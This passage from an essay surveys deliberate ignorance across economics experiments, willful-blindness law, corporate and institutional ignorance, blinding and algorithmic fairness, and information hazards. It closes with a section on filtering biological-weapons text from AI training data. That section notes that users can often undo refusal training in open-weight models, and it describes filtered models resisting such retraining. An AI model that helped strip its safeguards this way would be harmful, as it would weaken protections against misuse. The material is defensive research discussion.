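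### Self-image or inattention?

Some people in these experiments may fail to click because they don't notice the button or don't bother to press it, not because they want an excuse. Vu and Molho report in *Reluctant altruism* that the economists Christine Exley and Judd Kessler found that participants avoided information about other people's payoffs even when their choice could not affect their own earnings, so they had no selfish act to excuse. The design of the screen also matters a good deal. In an experiment by Zachary Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to ask for ignorance instead of information.

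Laziness cannot explain why people in some experiments stayed ignorant even when it cost them money. Grossman and Hua also report that when ignorance was the default but no longer gave participants an excuse to be selfish, they readily clicked to get the information. And in the meta-analysis, people who chose to look were more generous than people who received the same information automatically. If people failed to look only because they weren't paying attention, we would expect the two groups to be about equally generous, unless attentive people are also kinder.

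If people do want an excuse, they might want it for themselves or for an audience. In one condition of the 20-country experiment, the researchers published each person's choice online, which had almost no effect on generosity. The gap in generosity between full and hidden information was larger among guilt-prone people than among others. Both findings suggest that people are protecting their self-image. If so, willful ignorance partly resembles the refusals in the previous section, since the person is protecting a pleasant belief about herself.

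Other audiences may matter more. In a briefing on the experiment, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho notes that the observers were anonymous strangers who could not affect a participant's reputation. An older experiment that Vu and Molho describe gave people $10 to divide with a recipient, or $9 if they left quietly and the recipient never heard about the game. Four in ten took the $9. Almost nobody left when the recipient would not have learned about the game anyway, so those who took the $9 were giving up $1 to keep the recipient from finding out.

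The size of the effect is hard to predict. Across 14 studies that used the 2007 game, Grossman and Hua found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44 percent. Norwegian samples and some experiments on donations and trust showed no effect, and small changes in wording or layout can change the results substantially. The 40 percent in the meta-analysis is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would avoid the facts in a particular situation outside the laboratory.

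Related findings on excuses have replicated less well. Ahumada and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people used a small risk that a donation would fail as a reason to keep the money. Having their own money at stake lowered the value people put on a risky donation by 9.8 percentage points in the original experiment, but by only 4.7 in the replication. In another experiment, people who could take more from a partner were more likely to believe that the partner was corrupt. That difference shrank from 32.5 points to 22.5 in the replication.

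People who used ignorance as an excuse also did not tend to use the other excuses. Vu and Molho suggest that reluctant altruists may be a distinct type of person, generous only when they cannot avoid it. The lack of correlation counts against this idea, although Ahumada and colleagues point out people might be unwilling to use several excuses in quick succession in front of the same experimenter.

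### How well the excuse works on others

In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook should have been aware that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that this was "in effect willful blindness". *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) uses the exchange to introduce research on how people judge such cases. People generally place less blame on someone who chose not to know than on someone who knew, but more than on someone who was ignorant by accident.

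Kirfel and colleagues think observers infer that someone who refuses to learn a fact probably suspects what it is and probably doesn't care much about the people it concerns. Observers also consider what the person would have done with the information. In one experiment, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product. If he had chosen not to learn about the harm, they thought it more likely that he would have launched the product anyway. When the researchers told participants what he would have done, it mattered less to them whether his ignorance was deliberate. People also assign less blame when the information would have been expensive to get, because the cost is an innocent reason for not having it.

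### Willful blindness

Criminal courts often do not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse. Many crimes require knowledge, so a smuggler could otherwise escape conviction by never looking in the trunk. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a leading American case, the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He said he did not know about the drugs, but there was evidence that he had noticed the compartment and chosen not to investigate.

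The Supreme Court set out a general test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a French firm's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check for relevant patents without telling him what it had copied, and he found none. Under the ruling, as reproduced by FindLaw, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must also "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The Court held that Pentalpha had met both conditions, and that they require more than recklessness or negligence.

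The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, is similar. It also says that jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs, or was merely "negligent, careless, or foolish". Most of the ignorance in the wiggle-room experiments would fail these tests. A participant who doesn't click believes there is only a 50% chance of a conflict, and it is doubtful that not clicking counts as a deliberate action.

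The False Claims Act counts deliberate ignorance as a form of knowing. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacies accused of overcharging government health programs, the Supreme Court explained that this covers people who are aware of a substantial risk that their claims are false and intentionally avoid checking. A "substantial risk" sounds easier to prove than the "high probability" in the *Global-Tech* test, but the ruling interprets only this statute and does not replace that test.

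Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to treat people who avoid knowledge as if they had it. The majority in *Global-Tech* gave two traditional reasons for doing so: people who blind themselves are just as culpable as those who know, and anyone who knows enough to avoid the proof in effect knows already. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented in *Global-Tech* and had dissented in *Jewell* as an appeals judge, found neither reason convincing. The second does seem too strong. A courier who is 80 percent sure that his suitcase contains drugs does not know that it does, and he might have refused to carry it if he had opened it.

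Some theorists therefore accept equal culpability only if the person would have done the same thing with full knowledge. The wiggle-room experiments suggest that many people would not have. In the original study, 63 percent of participants chose selfishly when the consequences were hidden, compared with 27 percent of those who knew them. More than half of the selfish choices under hidden information therefore seem to have come from people who would have been fair if they had known. Their reluctance to hurt someone knowingly counts in their favor, but it did not help the stranger who got $1, and they could have prevented that harm with one click. It seems reasonable to blame them somewhat less than people who knew, as most observers do, and the law could reflect this with a lighter sentence instead of an acquittal.

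### Companies that skip the test

A company's ignorance is harder to judge because its knowledge lies scattered among employees, databases and software. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring how easily a company could have found something out. Each method of checking a fact gets a score:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + cost / reference cost)

The reference cost depends on the context. If it is eight hours of work, a ten-minute automated test that is wrong 1 percent of the time scores about 0.97. A 160-hour search through paper archives with the same error rate scores about 0.05.

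In Perrier's account, a score near 1 helps show willful blindness when a company already suspects a problem and deliberately avoids the test. In one example, a data scientist working on a drug trial notices signs of a serious side effect. A simple statistical test would settle the matter, but her manager, worried about the drug's approval, orders her not to run it. In another, a regulator has warned a bank about certain suspicious transactions, and the bank's manager tells staff not to search for them until the next audit. A company might also refuse to run a routine check on an automated system because it would probably reveal the system's flaws.

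Perrier applies a different standard to a company that uses AI to screen job applicants and never audits it for bias. The charge is constructive knowledge, meaning the company should have known about the bias because a cheap and reliable audit was available. This charge doesn't require proof that a manager suspected anything.

The score is useful evidence of how easy it was to know, but it cannot establish what anyone believed, which is one of the two requirements of the *Global-Tech* test. The score also depends heavily on the reference cost, which a court would have to choose. With a reference cost of one minute, the ten-minute test would score only 0.09. Perrier has tried the method only in a toy simulation with 62 invented documents. Still, the method addresses a real weakness in the law. As automated tests become cheaper, companies will find it harder to argue that they had an innocent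 reason for not running them.

### Ignorance produced in others

Sociologists object that the study of deliberate ignorance concentrates on the wrong people. The historian Robert Proctor helped establish agnotology, the study of how ignorance is made and maintained. His best-known example is the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research and publicity that made the dangers of smoking look uncertain. The companies understood the dangers and profited from their customers' ignorance.

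The sociologist Linsey McGoey argues that institutions often treat ignorance as a resource. In *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), she examined the approval of Ketek, an antibiotic later linked to liver failure, and found that manufacturers, doctors and regulators often compete to claim they knew the least about a drug's safety. Although organizations usually gain authority from what they know, after a disaster the one that received the fewest reports may be the safest from blame. Her argument is hard to test because an organization that succeeds in avoiding knowledge leaves little evidence that it did so on purpose.

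Hertwig and Engel's definition of deliberate ignorance leaves out the tobacco companies' campaign. So does the definition in Berkman, Frankenreiter and colleagues' *The Deep Structure of Deliberate Ignorance*, which covers only barriers to information that people or groups create for themselves. The restriction makes sense for decision theory, since hiding facts from other people raises no puzzle about rationality.

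The definition of deliberate ignorance works less well for institutions, which can keep themselves and others ignorant with a single decision. A manager who forbids testing a drug for side effects keeps both the company and patients from learning about them. Only the company's ignorance meets the definition, even though the patients will take the drug.

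## Choosing not to know in order to prevent bias or harm

Good's theorem assumes that a person is certain she will conditionalize. Neth thinks hardly anyone should be certain of this. A stroke could damage a person's judgment, and psychologists have documented common errors such as the gambler's fallacy, in which people who have just seen a fair coin land heads expect tails next. Someone who knows about this research has evidence that she might make the same errors, even if she never has.

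Take the bettor from the horse race. If she reads the weather report correctly, she backs the favored horse and expects to gain 25 cents. If she gets it backwards, she backs a horse with only a ¼ chance of winning and expects ¼ × $1 − ¾ × $2 = −$1.25. With a probability m of misreading the report, her expected payoff from listening is:

(1 − m) × 0.25 + m × (−1.25) = 0.25 − 1.5m

This is negative when m is more than 1/6. She then does better to refuse the report and not bet.

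She could instead listen to the report and allow for her own unreliability. She would then give the horse she thinks is favored a 0.75 − 0.5m chance of winning. That falls below the two-thirds she needs for a worthwhile bet exactly when m exceeds 1/6, in which case she would decline to bet and lose nothing. Misreading therefore hurts her only if she forgets, after hearing the report, how likely she was to misread it. This is a reasonable fear, because people who commit the gambler's fallacy usually don't notice.

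Neth compares such a person to Odysseus, who knew that he would lose his judgment when he heard the Sirens' song. He could still listen because he had his crew tie him to the mast first. People who cannot restrain themselves in advance can only avoid the information.

Neth also proves that for anyone who sees any chance of failing to conditionalize, there is some possible decision in which she should refuse free information. He assumes that her errors have no systematic connection with which act is really best. The result is weaker than it sounds because the proof uses a decision in which the information would be useless even to a perfect reasoner, so the slightest risk of misusing it is enough reason to refuse it. When the information is useful, she needs to see a larger risk before she should refuse. In one of Neth's examples, a gambler can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before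 betting on the next. She should watch unless she sees more than a 1/7 chance that she will overreact.

His argument offers another explanation for why people refuse some kinds of information. A patient may decline a blood test because she expects to mistake a random fluctuation for a worrying trend and get treatment she doesn't need. An investor may stop checking her portfolio because she knows small losses tempt her to sell.

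### Self-discipline

A person may understand a fact perfectly and still misuse it because her will is weak. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) modeled someone whose future self will care too little about delayed harm.

Suppose that smoking next year would give a nonsmoker pleasure worth 4 and later cause her harm worth either 6 or 14, with equal probability. Today she counts pleasure and harm equally, so she would rather not smoke in either case. But next year she will count the later harm at only half its value. If she stays ignorant, she will compare 4 with half the average harm of 10, which is 5, and she won't smoke. If she learns that the harm is 6, she will compare 4 with 3 and start smoking, a net loss of 2 by her present standards. If she learns that it is 14, she still won't smoke, so finding out leaves her worse off by 1 on average.

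Now suppose the possible harms are 2 and 18. The average is the same, but if the harm is 2, smoking is worth it even by her present standards, so finding out gains her 1 on average. She therefore has reason to avoid the facts only if the lower harm could be between 4 and 8, where smoking is bad for her but not bad enough to stop her from smoking.

Carrillo and Mariotti proved that in their model, a person's successive selves are better off in the equilibria where the person stops learning for this reason than if the person learned everything. There is some evidence that real people can use ignorance in a similar way. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants did tedious tasks for either €1 or €0.10 each. Given the choice, 31.6 percent preferred not to know their rate until they had finished. They worked as well as those who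 learned they had the high rate and better than those who learned they had the low one, though they may have been keener workers to begin with.

Other people avoid facts in order to give in to temptation. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, Thunström, Nordström and colleagues offered participants restaurant-style meals with free calorie information. Fifty-eight percent ignored the information, and this led those at risk to eat significantly more. We therefore can't tell from a refusal alone whether someone is avoiding information to resist temptation or to give in to it.

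### Blinding

Institutions often don't trust their members to ignore a fact, so they withhold it. This practice, called blinding, resembles John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own race, sex, wealth or talents. He thought they would choose fair principles because nobody could tailor them to suit herself. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, see a similar function in real blinding. However, real blinding usually addresses a different problem from Rawls's veil, which counters self-interest by hiding people's own position from them. Anonymous marking, for example, hides information about the students that might prejudice the examiner.

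Which information should be hidden depends on the decision. Hertwig and colleagues note that American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record out of the trial that determines guilt, but that the record plays a crucial part in sentencing. *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*, by Teichman, Talley and colleagues, distinguishes four methods: never creating the information, destroying it, shielding people from it, and telling them to ignore it. Never creating it is the most secure. Telling people to ignore what they have already heard is often ineffective, even with judges.

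The best-known evidence for blinding comes from orchestras that had musicians audition behind a screen. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) collected records from eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 audition rounds from the late 1950s to 1995. To control for differences in talent, they compared how the same musician fared with and without a screen. In a 1997 version of the paper, they reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 percent, and her chance of winning the final round severalfold. They estimated that blind auditions could explain 30 to 55 percent of the increase in women's share of new hires since 1970.

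The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged in the published paper's abstract that some estimates had large standard errors and that one persistent effect was in the opposite direction. A critique, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, points to their results on hiring. In completely blind auditions, women were about 5 percentage points more likely to be hired than men, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate for all auditions was only about 1 point.

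The statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out how the 50 percent figure was calculated, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). Goldin replied that it came from looking only at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The noisy data don't show that screens had no effect, and Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, found that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after introducing screens. The screens probably helped, but the 50 percent figure deserves little weight.

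Blinding can also backfire. In an experiment with the French public employment service, the economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon randomly gave employers either ordinary or anonymous résumés. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015) reports that candidates from immigrant families or deprived neighborhoods had about a one in ten chance of an interview with ordinary résumés, but only about one in 22 with anonymous ones. The employers had volunteered, and were probably more sympathetic to these candidates than most. They seem to have made allowances for an employment gap or a weak qualification when they could see a candidate's background, but anonymous résumés showed the weakness without the background.

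### Fairness through unawareness

Developers can try to make a model fair by leaving protected attributes such as race or sex out of its inputs, an approach called fairness through unawareness. Blinding a computer program seems easier than blinding an employer, because the developer can delete a column of data. The approach sometimes works. Hertwig and colleagues cite a study in which removing gendered language from clinical notes reduced gender bias in medical classification without making it less accurate.

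The usual obstacle is proxies, other variables that carry the same information. In a segregated city, a postal code is a strong clue to race, so a model trained on biased decisions can reproduce the bias without ever receiving anyone's race. A biased target causes a separate problem. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used American program for choosing patients for extra care gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, although it did not use race. It predicted future health costs as a stand-in for illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. The developers needed to predict something other than cost, and adding race to the inputs would not have fixed the problem.

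Blindness can be unfair even without proxies or a biased target. Suppose a company accepts applicants who score at least 75 on a test, and the test understates the ability of one group by 10 points. A blind model rejects an applicant from that group who scores 70, though her true ability is 80, and accepts someone from the other group whose score and true ability are both 76. By applying the same cutoff to both, the company picks the weaker candidate. A model that used each applicant's group could add the missing 10 points, much as the French employers seem to have done.

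Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and a colleague proved a general result of this kind in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). They compared a college that cares only about how well its students will perform with one that also wants to admit more students from a disadvantaged group. Both should rank applicants with the most accurate prediction available, including race if it improves the prediction. The second college should then set a different cutoff for each group to admit more disadvantaged students. Hiding race from the model makes the ranking within each group less accurate, so the college ends up with weaker students, fewer disadvantaged students, or both. Data on American students supported the argument.

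Courts face a similar problem when they estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Hertwig and colleagues report that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Using gender would let courts detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety.

The law often forbids such corrections. Since 1991, American civil rights law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs because of race or sex. The company in the example could not legally add the 10 points and would have to find a better test.

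Moral arguments support this restriction. The 10-point error is an average, so a member of the disadvantaged group whose score was accurate would get points she hadn't earned, and someone else might lose a place because of a trait he cannot change. A model that uses race to help a group can also use it to hurt the group whenever that makes predictions more accurate. Teichman and colleagues add that ordinary people can easily understand a rule that removes certain data, but not most statistical corrections. These are good reasons to be wary of group-based scoring, but they don't make the rejected applicant's treatment fair.

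Part of the conflict disappears if the people who check a model have access to sensitive data withheld from the model. Teichman and colleagues imagine a population in which 90 percent belong to one race. A program that is right about all of them and wrong about everyone else is 90 percent accurate, so it has a higher overall accuracy than a program that is 85 percent accurate for both races. Nobody could discover this disparity without recording race. The European Union's AI Act accordingly lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

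Language models make proxies harder to remove because they can infer personal traits from ordinary text. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had models screen résumés. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help, and the models could infer race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended. The researchers then found patterns in the models' internal activity that correlated with race and gender and neutralized them, which usually reduced the gap to below 1 percent. This method blinds a model more thoroughly than deleting names does, but it would not help the applicant who scored 70, whose problem was that the model had too little information about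 her.

Angelina Wang and colleagues tested the opposite risk in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). They wrote 16,000 questions about when groups should be treated differently. A correct answer would reflect, for example, that the American military draft applies to men and not to women. Across ten models, they found that common methods for reducing bias could make such answers worse.

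### Dangerous knowledge

Some facts are dangerous because of what other people might do with them. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that name to risks that arise from the spread of true information. He included bare ideas as well as detailed instructions, since learning that something is possible can prompt people to work on it.

Hertwig and Engel's example was research on H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about half the people with confirmed infections but rarely passes between humans. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States created versions that spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year.

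Leaving out the details would have hidden a discovery from other people. Only the pause was deliberate ignorance, because the researchers were declining to learn something themselves. Not doing an experiment prevents its results from being stolen or leaked. Withholding the details could not ensure that, because many people already knew the results. The advisory board changed its mind within months, and both papers appeared in full.

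But a pause works only if everybody joins it. Suppose ten laboratories each judge independently whether a dangerous experiment is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A laboratory that finds itself more optimistic than all the others therefore has a reason to hold back.

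Biologists are now trying to agree on a limit on research before anyone reaches it. Many of the molecules of life can be left-handed or right-handed, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms from those shared by all known organisms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defenses of humans, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators. They thought creating one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

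Most of the disagreement is about the steps that come before a living mirror cell. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 group did not want to stop research on them. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make them much easier to produce but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Banning mirror ribosomes would give up a real medical benefit to avoid a danger that is still theoretical, but waiting to impose a ban until someone is close to a living cell may be too late, since most of the necessary knowledge will be public by then.

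### Removing knowledge from AI models

AI developers can keep dangerous material out of what a model learns. This is closer to hiding information than to deliberate ignorance, since the developer knows what it removed and wants to keep it from the model's users. The approach is most attractive for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers can train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training with little effort.

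Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological weapons filtered out. The filter searched for suspicious terms and ran the documents it found through a small classifier, which added less than 1 percent to the computation required. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about biological threats but equally well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of dangerous text (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine may soon regain access to what the filter removed.

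Filtering may do less to limit hacking than to limit biological weapons. A strong programmer can often work out how to attack software from knowing how it works, whereas someone building a biological weapon probably depends more on specific facts that are hard to guess. If so, filtering will protect least in fields where general skill is enough, and it may become less effective in other fields as models get better at reasoning.

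Secrecy also hinders defenders. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments argued that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubted that this would help much, because a mutation's effects vary between strains. In computer security the problem is more direct, because a programmer needs to understand an attack to fix the flaw behind it. An AI model that cannot explain the attack is less useful to her, and a capable attacker may have another model.

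Leaving a risk unstudied has a similar drawback. Without research into how a mirror bacterium might infect people, nobody would have known to avoid making one or been able to prepare a defense. Outsiders also need dangerous knowledge to check a developer's claims. A tester has to know what to ask to find out whether a filtered model really lacks knowledge of biological weapons, but an attacker could learn what to look for from a public list of the right questions. Developers can instead share the list with a few vetted testers, but everyone else must then trust the testers' report.
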